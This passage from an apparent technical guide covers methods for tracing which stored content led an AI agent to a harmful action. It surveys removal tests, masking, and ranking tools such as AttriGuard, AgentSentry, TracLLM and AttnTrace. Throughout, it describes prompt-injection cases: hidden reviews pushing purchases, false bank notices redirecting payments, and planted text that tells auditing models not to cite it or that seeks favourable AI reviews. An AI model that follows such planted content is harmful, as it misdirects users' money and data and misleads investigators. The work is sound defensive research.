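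An investigator should therefore use reasoning text to find candidates and other evidence to confirm them. If the bookkeeper's agent names the notice, the investigator still has to check that the notice was in the model input, that the number wasn't available from an earlier source, and that the action changes when the notice is removed. If the agent names only the firm's policy, the notice and the hidden block both remain candidates.

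## Re-running a step with content removed

A removal test reruns the model on its stored input with one piece of content removed. It can confirm or rule out content that the agent's reasoning suggests influenced the decision. The test doesn't open a browser or carry out the model's actions, so it still works after the site has changed or closed. It provides the most direct evidence that the model used something it received.

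The measure is again the effect of content *c* on the recorded action *a*, given the stored input *x*:

Δ(*c*) = P(*a* | *x*) − P(*a* | *x* without *c*).

A result near 1 is strong evidence that the content mattered. A negative result means the content made the action less likely, as a fraud warning might.

### Restoring the step

The restored input has to match everything the model received, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the images at their final size, and the agent's earlier actions and notes. The investigator also needs the same model version and sampling settings.

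The re-run should begin before the model's reasoning for that step. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new account given in the notice. If that sentence stays in the input, the model will probably repeat the action even without the notice, and the notice will wrongly appear to have had no influence.

The investigator first runs the unaltered input several times to see how often the model repeats the recorded action. If the action appears in none of 20 runs, its true rate is probably below 16%. The original action may have been a fluke, part of the input may be missing, or the model may have changed. When the action never recurs, removing content can't make it less frequent, so the test can't show whether that content influenced the decision.

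Companies retire models, as OpenAI did with the main one in the Hugging Face case, and sometimes update them under the same name. An investigator can run the test on a successor, but the result describes the successor's behavior. If the successor follows the false notice, it becomes more plausible that the older model did too, but if it ignores the notice, its maker may have trained it to resist such text.

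### An invented example with 20 runs

In this invented case, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle. The agent buys one and adds a €29 protection plan that the user didn't ask for. The model input at that step contains a customer review, hidden from human visitors, with an instruction for shopping assistants to add the plan.

Before running anything, the investigator decides what counts as the same action. In this case, it is adding the plan to the order, whichever button the agent uses. Requiring identical click coordinates would be too strict, since two clicks a few pixels apart can press the same button, and it would be too loose to count any purchase.

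The model adds the plan in 17 of 20 unaltered runs and in 1 of 20 runs without the review, so the measured effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. Chance affects both counts. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a true rate estimated from a small number of runs, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 64% to 95% with the review and 1% to 24% without it. The ranges are far apart, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Combining them by Newcombe's method, a common way to compare two rates, puts the effect itself between 52 and 91 percentage points.

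Three runs of each version would not have been enough. Even if the agent had added the plan every time with the review and never without it, the intervals would be 44% to 100% and 0% to 56%, which overlap.

The counts can also be used to estimate the chance that the purchase under investigation depended on the review. If the review never discouraged the agent from adding the plan, about 1 in 17 of the harmful runs would have happened without the review, so the chance is about 16 in 17, or 94%.

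These intervals cover random variation but not a change in the service during the test. The investigator can reduce that risk by alternating between the two versions instead of running all 20 of one first. If the investigator tests many candidates, a few harmless ones will seem to matter by chance, so any candidate that stands out needs a fresh set of runs.

### Removing text without breaking the page

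Deleting text can change an action for reasons unrelated to what the text said. If a page announces 12 reviews and only 11 follow, the model may react to the mismatch. One control is to delete a harmless review of similar length instead. If that alone cuts the number of runs that repeat the original action from 17 to 9, the deletion itself is affecting the model, and the result for the suspect review is unreliable.

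The investigator should remove the content from the stored model input, not from the saved page. If the harness cuts page text at 3,000 characters, deleting a 400-character review from the page would bring up to 400 characters of new text into the input, and the test would measure the effect of both the deletion and the added text.

Replacing text usually leaves a more natural page than deleting it. *CAPED* (2026) describes a privacy tool for phone agents that replaces names with numbered placeholders, so the agent can still follow references to the same person. An investigator could similarly replace the suspect review with an ordinary one, which would keep the number of reviews correct.

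When the content supplies a value, changing the value can reveal more than removing it. In the payment case, the number 9032 is in both the visible notice and a hidden block. The investigator could change it to 5518 in the notice and 6640 in the block, then see which number the agent writes down. If it writes 5518 in nearly every run, it is reading the notice. However, the two numbers now contradict each other, and the model may respond to the contradiction. Swapping the two numbers and repeating the runs would show whether the agent's choice depends on where the number appears or on the number itself.

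### Two copies of one instruction

Suppose the seller in the kettle case also put the instruction in the alt text of a product picture. These counts are invented too.

| Model input | Runs in which the agent adds the plan |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17 of 20 |
| Without the review | 16 of 20 |
| Without the alt text | 17 of 20 |
| Without either | 1 of 20 |

As with the notice and the inbox message in the payment case, removing one item at a time would clear both copies. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, use a formula that detects this pattern. They study robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and they measure how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a single stored input, the formula is

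*I* = P(with both) − P(with only the first) − P(with only the second) + P(with neither).

Here the result is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.80 + 0.05 = −0.75. A strongly negative value suggests that either item can substitute for the other.

A positive value suggests that the items work together. If the review named the plan, the alt text called it compulsory, and the agent needed both, removing either would reduce the rate to about 5%. The formula would give 0.85 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.80. Removal scores can't serve as shares of responsibility, because each item would have a separate effect of 80 points and the two would add up to 160.

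Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten suspect items make 1,024 possible inputs, which take 20,480 runs at 20 runs each. The defence in *CausalArmor* (2026) removes passages one at a time, which takes far fewer runs but can miss duplicates. A practical compromise is to remove all ten items together and, if the action stops, restore each one on its own. This takes 240 runs, including the 20 on the unaltered input. It would identify the review and the alt text as each sufficient to cause the action, but it could miss items that work only in combination.

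### AttriGuard

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns the removal test into a defence that works while an agent is running. Before the agent carries out a tool call, a structured command such as a bank transfer with a recipient and an amount, AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make the call if outside content could inform it but not direct it.

He and colleagues define the ideal measure, the control effect, as

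log P(call | original content) − log P(call | content that can only inform).

This is a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 5% to 85% gives the same result as a rise from 0.1% to 1.7%, although the agent would still rarely make the call in the second case. The logarithm is also undefined if a call never occurs in one set of runs. The difference between the two rates is more useful to an investigator. Commercial models don't usually expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard calculates neither measure and instead checks whether the call reappears in a second run.

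The agent proposes a call using the original content. A separate model then rewrites what the agent's tools returned. At the mildest setting, it turns data structures that resemble commands into ordinary sentences. The default setting also changes text addressed to the agent into third-person statements about what the text says. The strongest setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

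AttriGuard next runs the same agent on the rewritten content but keeps the record of the agent's earlier actions unchanged, a method He and colleagues call teacher-forced replay. If the second run chose its own path from the beginning, small differences in planning would accumulate, and the two runs could disagree for reasons unrelated to the content.

The last stage compares the proposed call with the calls in the second run. The proposed call fails if none of them uses the same tool, and passes if one uses the same tool with the same details, apart from formatting. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model judges whether the proposed call is still consistent with the user's task, given what the second run proposed. AttriGuard carries out calls that pass. It blocks the others and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

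He et al. tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. They left out attacks that the design doesn't cover, which reduced 944 attack cases to 882. Across four kinds of known attack, an average of 16.89% succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 15.48% against a Llama 3.3 70B agent. With AttriGuard, none succeeded, and neither did any attacks in a further 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, which is less realistic.

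Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini and 6 on Llama. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a particular website. A mild suggestion that the site had more information was enough, so the text contained no obvious command for AttriGuard to weaken.

An investigator can reuse the replay with a fixed history, but AttriGuard's rewriting tests for a narrower kind of influence than removal does. The rewritten portal notice would still show that the new account ends in 9032. Because the firm's rule makes the portal the authority on bank details, the agent would probably still use that account, and AttriGuard would allow the payment. Deleting the notice would also remove the account details and reveal that the payment depended on them. If deletion stops the payment but rewriting doesn't, the notice probably influenced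 the agent as information rather than as a command.

He and colleagues' experiments also illustrate why the unaltered runs matter. They set the models to choose the most likely output and fixed the random seeds, but results still varied occasionally, mainly because providers can send identical requests to different systems. On the travel tasks, which need up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard reduced the Llama agent's completion rate by about 20% even without an attack, because the agent's calls differed between the two runs. An investigator who compared one original run with one altered run could mistake that variation for an effect of the removed content.

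The matching rule also affects the results. When He and colleagues required every detail of a call to match on GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 64.71% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.59% under a more flexible rule. The flexible rule depends on judging whether a call suits the user's task, whereas an investigator needs to know whether the agent did the same thing in both runs. If a person or a model decides this, the investigator should hide from them which runs had content removed.

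### AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the removal test. Each time a tool returns outside content, AgentSentry saves a snapshot before the agent's next action. It then compares up to four versions of the step, using saved tool results so that no test run contacts a website or changes anything.

| User's request | Outside content |
|---|---|
| Original | Original |
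| Replaced by a fixed question | Original |
| Replaced by a fixed question | Suspect passages neutralised |
| Original | Suspect passages neutralised |

AgentSentry asks the model a fixed question about whether the outside content tries to direct the agent. If it does, the model must quote the relevant passages and may also write the action they call for. AgentSentry then finds these passages in the saved content, neutralises them and keeps the rest.

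Two actions count as the same if they contain the same tool calls with the same details, ignoring differences such as capital letters and the order of the calls. The main score is

P(action | original content) − P(action | neutralised content),

with the user's original request in place both times. This is Δ for the quoted passages. Another score measures whether the action that the passages called for disappears when AgentSentry neutralises them. An alarm requires both scores to be positive, unless a trend over three consecutive checks, or a match with an action exposed earlier, sets it off instead.

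One test run shows the difference between finding an instruction and showing that it had an effect. A calendar entry told the agent to read the user's email, forward it to a stranger and delete the sent message. The fixed question exposed this instruction at the first two checks, but the agent's next actions were an ordinary contact lookup and creating the lunch event the user had requested. Neither changed when AgentSentry neutralised the instruction. At the third check, the agent was about to read the email, and neutralising the instruction removed that action. An investigator with only the model inputs would have found the same instruction at all three checks.

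Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AgentSentry on a newer version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). No attack succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the true attack success rate is 0.39% for each model. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2, 5 and 4 of 97 harmless tasks, respectively.

They also tested AttriGuard, which performed worse than He and colleagues report. On average, between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two teams used different models, and the extra failures may include attacks that He and colleagues had excluded. A team may also set up a rival's system less carefully than its own, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

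Both are studies of prevention, so their success rates don't measure how often an investigator would identify the right source. AgentSentry ran each version only once, which suits a defence that has to respond in seconds but leaves wide uncertainty. If an action appears in the single run of one version and not in the other, the Wilson intervals for how often it occurs are 21% to 100% and 0% to 79%. An investigator has time to run each version 20 or 100 times from the same snapshot, provided the operator kept it.

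The fixed question could help an investigator find candidates in a long input, but choosing the wrong passages makes the test unreliable. On 560 office tasks with Qwen3-Max, two weaker ways of finding the passages let attacks succeed in 21.07% and 19.82% of cases, while the full method let none succeed. Cutting too little of a passage causes a similar problem. In a smaller test, 2 of 19 harmful actions got past AgentSentry, and 6 did when Zhang, Xu and colleagues halved each neutralised passage. An investigator who deletes only one sentence of a longer instruction could therefore wrongly conclude that the instruction had no influence.

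The two harmful actions that the full method failed to stop are the most relevant to the payment case. In both, outside content presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry found no instruction to neutralise, so its test had nothing to remove. The portal's false account number is the same kind of content, so an investigator has to test suspicious facts as well as suspicious instructions.

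### A source several steps back

By step 4 of the payment case, the agent can copy 9032 from its own note, so removing the notice at that step may change nothing, even if the notice was still in the model input. Keeping the earlier actions fixed makes a replay more stable, but it also preserves any influence the source already had on those actions.

The investigator can test each link separately. At step 2, the question is whether removing the notice stops the agent writing 9032. At step 4, it is whether removing that number from the note stops the agent typing it. Take the earlier counts for writing the number, 95 of 100 runs with the notice and 2 of 100 without it, and suppose the agent then types it in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 2 of 100 without it. If the notice affects step 4 only through the note, the probability of typing 9032 is

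0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.86

with the notice, and

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04

without it. The effect across both steps is about 82 percentage points. The calculation would be wrong if the notice had another route to step 4, such as a memory entry.

Running the whole session again would cover every route by which the removed content could have influenced the decision, but the agent might open a page that wasn't saved. A stored web session contains only the pages the original agent opened. Kim and Park can rerun whole sessions because their robots work in a simulator, which produces a new camera image whatever the robot does.

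Results for long sessions are weaker than the main AgentDojo results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the harmful action came long after the planted text, or depended on text from several places or from memory. AgentSentry failed to stop 11 of them and AttriGuard 71. Half of the attacks kept the user-approved recipient but got the agent to collect extra material first. AgentSentry failed to stop 7 of these 48 with its check for trends across steps, and 43 without it. The final message had the right recipient, so testing that step alone would probably have missed the earlier reading that caused the harm.

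### Covering part of a screenshot

AttriGuard and AgentSentry both work on text. When the suspect content is in a screenshot, the investigator has to cover it and see whether the action changes, a method called region masking. There is little evidence for using it on browser agents.

A mask has to cover the same content everywhere the model received it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested some agents that receive only a screenshot and others that also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields. If the investigator covers a pop-up's button in the screenshot but leaves it in the list, the model can still select it. The investigator therefore has to re-run the step with the button removed from the screenshot alone, from the list alone, and from both.

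In the phone-tapping study by Chen and colleagues, a region scores higher if the model's output stays likely when only that region is visible, and also if the output becomes unlikely when the region is covered. Using both tests helps when two banners contain the same instruction, because covering one may change nothing, but leaving only one visible may be enough to produce the tap.

The search method they used, from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), divides an image into regions and builds up the set with the highest score. The method needs the model's output probabilities. If a commercial service doesn't provide them, an investigator has to estimate them by repeating each test and counting the outcomes. Testing 64 regions 20 times each takes 1,280 runs. Chen and colleagues describe the phone study as preliminary.

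Covering the screen can also deprive an agent of more than the suspect content. *CogArena* (2026) removed every screenshot from agents taking psychology experiments in a web interface. Two tasks showed essential information only in images, and two gave it as text. If the agents had used screenshots only to read that information, the text tasks should have been largely unaffected. Scores fell on both kinds of task, and the most likely explanation is that the agents had also used the screenshots to navigate the interface. Covering half a page could change an agent's decision for the same reason.

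Smaller masks carry a similar risk. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a paper on hiding private details from phone agents, warns that such details are often part of the task, so simple masking can severely reduce an agent's usefulness. In the payment case, a box over the whole notice could also hide the button that leads to the invoice. The agent might then fail to note the account number because it couldn't find the invoice, and the test would exaggerate the notice's influence.

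A plain box can also look strange to a model. The tool in *CAPED* covers private areas with a blue-grey block, a border and an eye icon, then restores any needed controls that the block has covered. These markings show an agent that something is hidden, which is useful for privacy but undesirable in a removal test. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out that an image edit has to remove a specific object and still leave a natural picture, whereas a text edit has clear boundaries.

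In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tested a model on 120 questions about pictures. They used an image generator to replace the things the model mentioned in its explanations, then checked whether its answers changed. On a web page, a generator could fill the gap with distorted letters or a new button, which might also influence the model. If the archive contains the page's styles and fonts, redrawing the page from its saved code without the element would usually be cleaner, and it leaves no covering box for the model to notice.

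If that isn't possible, the investigator should try several kinds of cover. Kim and Park mainly replaced a robot's camera image with an average image, and checked their results with plain grey, blurring and random noise. For a web page, the surrounding background colour is a sensible first choice. Covering a harmless area of the same size provides a control. If hiding the notice stops the agent writing 9032 under every kind of cover, and hiding the harmless area doesn't, the notice is probably responsible. None of these studies planted a known visual cause on a web page and measured how often masking identified it, so the error rate for that conclusion isn't yet known.

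## Methods that rank stored content by likely influence

Removal tests are practical only for a short list of passages. A long browser session can leave 2,000 passages of page text in the stored model inputs, and testing each one 20 times would take 40,000 runs. Ranking methods score every passage by how strongly the recorded action seems to depend on it, so the investigator can limit removal tests to the top five or ten.

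Most of these methods are fast because the model doesn't have to write anything new. The software gives it the stored input followed by the recorded action, and calculates how probable that action was. If the action *a* consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, then

log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + log P(*a*₃ | *x*, *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

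The model computes every term in one pass. If the acting model is closed, the investigator may have to use an open model instead, and the scores then measure how that model responds to the text.

### Passages alone and in combination

One simple score measures how probable the recorded output is when the model receives only one passage. This misses passages that work together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads in one passage that Alice is taller than Bob and in another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither passage supports that conclusion alone. A leave-one-out score instead measures how far the probability falls when one passage is removed from the full input. It misses duplicates, as the removal test did with the two copies in the kettle case.

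The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players, handles both problems. The software shuffles the passages, adds them to the input one at a time, and records how much each one raises the probability of the action. A passage's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders.

In the kettle case, the agent added the protection plan in 5% of runs with neither copy of the instruction, 85% with only the review, 80% with only the alt text, and 85% with both. If the review is added first, it raises the rate by 80 points and the alt text adds nothing. In the other order, the alt text adds 75 points and the review adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, the review adds 42.5 points and the alt text 37.5, so both score as influential. Starting with both copies and removing only one lowers the rate by just 5 points for the review and 0 for the alt text.

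When there are many passages, the software can't try every order, so it samples a few. Even with only 20 sampled orders, the method took Wang and colleagues over an hour per output on stories averaging about 18,000 words.

### Searching in groups

TracLLM reduces the work of finding the most influential passages, such as the top five out of 200, by scoring passages in groups and discarding the groups with low scores.

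1. The software keeps halving the passages until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group and keeps the best five.
3. It halves the remaining groups, scores them again and keeps the best five, until each group is a single passage.

This takes at most 58 group scores. With 2,000 passages it would take at most 88, because each round halves the size of the groups. The search could still miss a suspect passage that shares a group with a warning against it, because their effects might cancel out and the software would discard both.

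TracLLM scores the groups in several ways and keeps the highest score for each passage. For the Shapley score, it averages only the largest 20% of the recorded increases, because a passage that depends on another to have an effect adds little whenever it comes before the other one.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction at five random places in a long document to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They cut the document into 100-word passages and used each method to select five of them. These results are for 100 stories and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

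| Method | Named passages that were planted | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 95% | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 21% | 464 |
| Shapley with 5 shuffles | 71% | 1,043 |
| ContextCite | 78% | 648 |
| Gradient | 5% | 11 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 25% | 3 |
| TracLLM | 96% | 645 |

ContextCite repeatedly removes random sets of passages and fits a linear formula to the results. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output's probability is to tiny changes in the numbers representing each token. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in place.

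Scoring each passage alone is a sensible first step because it worked almost as well as TracLLM and took five seconds instead of nearly 11 minutes. TracLLM did better in harder cases. When only one copy was planted, TracLLM found 93% of the planted passages on average across three sets of documents, compared with 84% for scoring passages alone. When the attack needed two passages together, TracLLM found 95% and scoring passages alone found 14%.

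TracLLM returns five passages even if fewer had any influence. With one planted instruction, only 24% of the passages it returned were planted, so if an investigator flagged the whole list as malicious, most of the passages they flagged would be harmless.

Wang and colleagues also checked their results by deleting the five passages that TracLLM identified. With three planted copies, the attacks worked on 77% to 96% of the documents before the deletion, depending on the set, and on at most 3% afterward. This is good evidence that the identified passages included the ones that made the attacks work.

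The Shapley version has been proven to always find the responsible passages if the output requires either every passage in a set or any one of them, and the list is at least as long as the set. Web pages can break these conditions. For example, an agent might trust a notice only if one of two other messages supports it, which fits neither pattern.

Most of the tests used long documents or passages retrieved from a database. One used an agent's memory with three planted records among 50, and TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted ones. Wang and colleagues report that it also worked on a mistake by Google's AI Overviews, which had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. The joke wasn't an attack, so a search for planted instructions would have missed it.

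### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, which process each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens. Attention weights are the proportions in that mixture. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to rank passages. It gives the model the input followed by the recorded output, and measures the attention weights from the output's tokens to each passage.

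A plain average over a passage gives poor results, because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the *K* tokens in a passage with the highest weights:

score(passage) = (1/*K*) × (sum of the *K* highest token weights).

Each token's weight is an average over all the model's layers, the attention heads in each layer, and the output tokens.

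Duplicates also lower attention scores. The weights for one output token add up to 1 within each attention unit, so if the model represents five tokens identically, none can get more than a fifth. An attacker who repeats an instruction therefore makes each copy look less important. To counter this, AttnTrace draws random subsets of the passages, scores each subset separately and averages the results. If each subset contains half the passages, about half the subsets that include the false notice on the portal will leave out the inbox message with the same number. In those subsets, the notice gets the attention it would otherwise share with the message.

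On HotpotQA, a set of questions that a model answers from retrieved texts, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted texts, compared with 80% for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100.

AttnTrace needs a model whose internal weights the investigator can read. For a closed product, Wang and colleagues suggest substituting an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Even with the original model, attention shows which text the model drew on, but the model might have taken the same action without that text.

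### Searching for instructions

PromptLocate, by Jia and colleagues, looks for injected instructions inside a longer text. Wang and colleagues, who present AttnTrace as a more general alternative, say that PromptLocate by design can't find planted falsehoods and wasn't built for long inputs. The first limitation would be serious in the payment case, because the notice contains only a claim that the printer has a new account, with no instruction to the agent. PromptLocate could therefore find nothing on the portal page and still be working correctly. AgentSentry missed false recipients for the same reason.

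Finding an instruction doesn't show that the agent followed it, so detection works better when combined with ranking. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to select the most influential passages, then ran existing detectors on only those passages. They report that this improved two detectors, DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, on long inputs. A passage that both ranks highly and contains an instruction is a stronger lead than one that does only one of these.

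### Probability changes across a session

The methods so far treat the input as a pile of passages. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use the order in which things happened. They reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time, such as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry, and measure how the probability of the final action changes. If *C*₁ to *C*ᵢ are the components so far, the gain from the latest one is

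*g*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ) − log P(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the probability that the bookkeeper's agent types 9032 is 0.0002 after it reads the invoice, 0.60 after it reads the portal and 0.90 after it writes its note. The portal's gain is log(0.60/0.0002) ≈ 8.0, using natural logarithms, and the note's is log(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.4. The portal gets most of the credit because it introduced the number, and the note gets little because it repeated it. This ranking correctly identifies where the number came from.

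The same feature causes mistakes with duplicates. If the agent had opened the inbox next and found the number there too, the inbox message would have scored close to zero, even though it could have caused the payment on its own. The bank's payment page might also get a large gain only because the agent has to open the page before it can fill in the form.

Once a component stands out, Qian and colleagues score its sentences. They add two measures: how much the log probability falls without the sentence, and how the sentence alone compares with the full text up to that point. The full-text term appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels out. What remains is

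log P(*a* | the sentence alone) − log P(*a* | everything except the sentence).

A high score therefore goes to a sentence that almost produces the action by itself and whose absence makes the action unlikely.

They tested this method on eight trajectories they had constructed, using Llama 3.1 70B. In one, an email contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the method ranked the email first among the components and the instruction first among the email's sentences. In another, which involved no attack, a finance assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method ranked first an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

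The top-ranked sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be two cases. A sentence counted as correct if all five people had marked it as a likely reason for the action. The test therefore measures agreement with careful readers, who could also be wrong about why the model acted.

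### Near and distant sources

The trajectory benchmark by Chen and colleagues is a larger test of similar methods. It contains 1,351 trajectories from simulated tasks and security tests, each labelled with one primary component. A language model drafted and checked the labels, and humans reviewed them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

The incremental baseline uses Qian and colleagues' gains, and the leave-one-out baseline removes each component from the full history. Overall, the incremental baseline ranked the labelled component first in 36.9% of trajectories, and leave-one-out did so in 53.7%. The results depend heavily on the distance between the source and the action. In the table, a near source comes immediately before the action, and a distant one has at least one other component in between.

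| Action | Source | Trajectories | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Near | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary task | Distant | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | Near | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | Distant | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Safety refusal | Near | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Safety refusal | Distant | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores for near sources in ordinary tasks mean very little, because usually only the system prompt and the user's request came before the action, and the request was the correct source.

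The unsafe actions matter most to an investigator. Leave-one-out found 85% of near sources but only 37% of distant ones, and distant sources were more common. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to competing explanations from the steps between the source and the action. Copying probably contributes too, as with the agent's note in the payment case.

Leave-one-out performed far better on refusals, while the incremental method found almost four times as many distant sources in ordinary tasks. Running both takes little compute, and a component that ranks highly in both is worth examining early.

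For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the components that spread the attack and those through which the agent carried it out. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the components that carried out the attack in its top three, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of those that spread it. The groups are small, with as few as 12 trajectories. Still, an investigator who uses leave-one-out should expect many of the agent's own steps in the list and should trace each one back.

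### Ranking by the question asked

Every method so far gives one ranking per action. Liu and colleagues instead trace an action differently for each question an auditor asks. They built a test set, A³Bench, with 1,396 auditing questions about simulated sessions in customer service and other office-style tasks. In the typical session, 23 steps come before the action, and 19 of them are irrelevant to the question.

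The questions are split almost evenly among four types: which policy an action is based on, where a value in the action came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action.

The method starts by writing an alternative action that lacks the feature in question. For the account number, the alternative would be to go ahead without committing to a number. A small open model receives the session and a choice between the recorded action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The software measures how strongly the model prefers the recorded action, then swaps the labels and averages the two results, in case the model favours one letter.

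It then calculates the gradient, which shows how sensitive that preference is to each token in the session. Tokens whose meaning is close to the words of the question get extra weight:

*w* = *g* × exp(*R*/*τ*),

where *g* is the size of the gradient, *R* is the similarity to the question, and *τ* controls how much the similarity counts. To score a step, the software adds up its tokens' weights and divides by the square root of their number. A plain sum would favour long steps, while an average could bury one decisive sentence in a long page.

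Three small models, each with 2 or 3 billion parameters, rank the steps separately. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses among the steps in their top threes.

Liu and colleagues compared this system with general-purpose models that read the whole session and named a source. They used 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 sessions, none of which they had used to tune the method. The system found the labelled source for 64.5% of the questions (95% interval 61.2% to 67.8%), and the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found it for 60.4% (57.3% to 63.6%). The intervals overlap slightly. The system took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, and Claude took 14.1 seconds through its commercial service.

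The averages hide large differences between kinds of question.

| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What lay behind an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

An investigator asking where 9032 came from would do much better with Claude than with the small models. In 73% of the small models' errors on such questions, they picked a later step that repeated the value, as in the ZIP code case. The score measures whether text is relevant and whether the choice is sensitive to it, but not which step mentioned the value first. For exact values, a text search in time order is a useful check.

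The small models are more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a single source. The best of the three ranked the labelled source first for 57% of the questions and in its top five for 87%. Agreement among the three also helps indicate when a choice is reliable. They all chose the same first step for 38% of the questions, and they were right in 77% of those cases.

GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them, but some remain uncertain. Two reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because another source was also plausible. Without those questions, the scores rise to 70.4% and 67.9%, and the lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.5.

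Liu and colleagues caution that these results describe the visible record, not causes inside the acting model, and one of their findings supports this. When the acting model was Qwen3.5-9B, some stand-ins that were worse at reproducing its actions were better than Qwen itself at finding the labelled sources. The method can evidently do well by recognising how a session fits together, in which case it can't show whether this particular model would have ignored the notice.

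### Screenshots are mostly untested

These studies ranked text and tool results, but none ranked parts of a screenshot against text in the same model input. A browser agent may receive both. If the model read 9032 from the picture of the notice and the stored text lacks the number, a text ranking will still put something first, perhaps the firm's policy on portals. The scores would not show that the real source was missing.

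An investigator could transcribe the screenshot and rank the transcript along with the other text. The transcript would include the text of a visible notice but lose its colour, size and position, which also affect what agents click. The region search from the phone-tapping study keeps those features, but it works on a single image and does not assess text elsewhere in the input.

The benchmark DeFA has 100 image and video trajectories, but it tests whether a method can locate the step where the agent went wrong, which may not be where the influential content entered. In the payment case, the failure might be step 5, when the agent confirmed a payment to a new account without asking anyone, although the notice came in at step 2. If a banner leads an agent to buy the more expensive of two suitable kettles, the task still succeeds, so there is no failure to locate.

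Finding failures is also difficult in text-only sessions. Liu and colleagues applied their method to Who&When, a collection of failed sessions with several cooperating agents. It identified the exact faulty step in 23.8% of the computer-generated sessions, where random guessing would have scored 19.1%, and in 15.5% of the hand-made ones, where guessing would have scored 4.2%.

### When a model reads the evidence

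Asking a capable model to read the log is simpler than computing scores, and it was also more accurate for values. But the log includes any text an attacker wrote on the page, which can mislead the investigator's model as well as the original agent.

Wang and colleagues tested this while comparing TracLLM with other methods. They planted false information in databases, had a model answer questions using those databases, and asked GPT-4o which passages supported the wrong answers. On three sets of questions, 88%, 88% and 77% of the passages it cited were planted. They then added to each planted text a request not to cite it, and the figures fell to 50%, 55% and 37%. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may resist such requests better, but an investigator can't assume they do.

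Claude's 98.8% on unsafe actions is encouraging, since many of those logs contained planted instructions. However, those instructions were aimed at the agent doing the task, not an auditor, so the score is little evidence of how well Claude would handle text written to deceive an auditor.

Wang and colleagues cite an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei that found researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, some in white or tiny letters, to get favourable reviews from AI systems. A scam site could address investigators in the same way.

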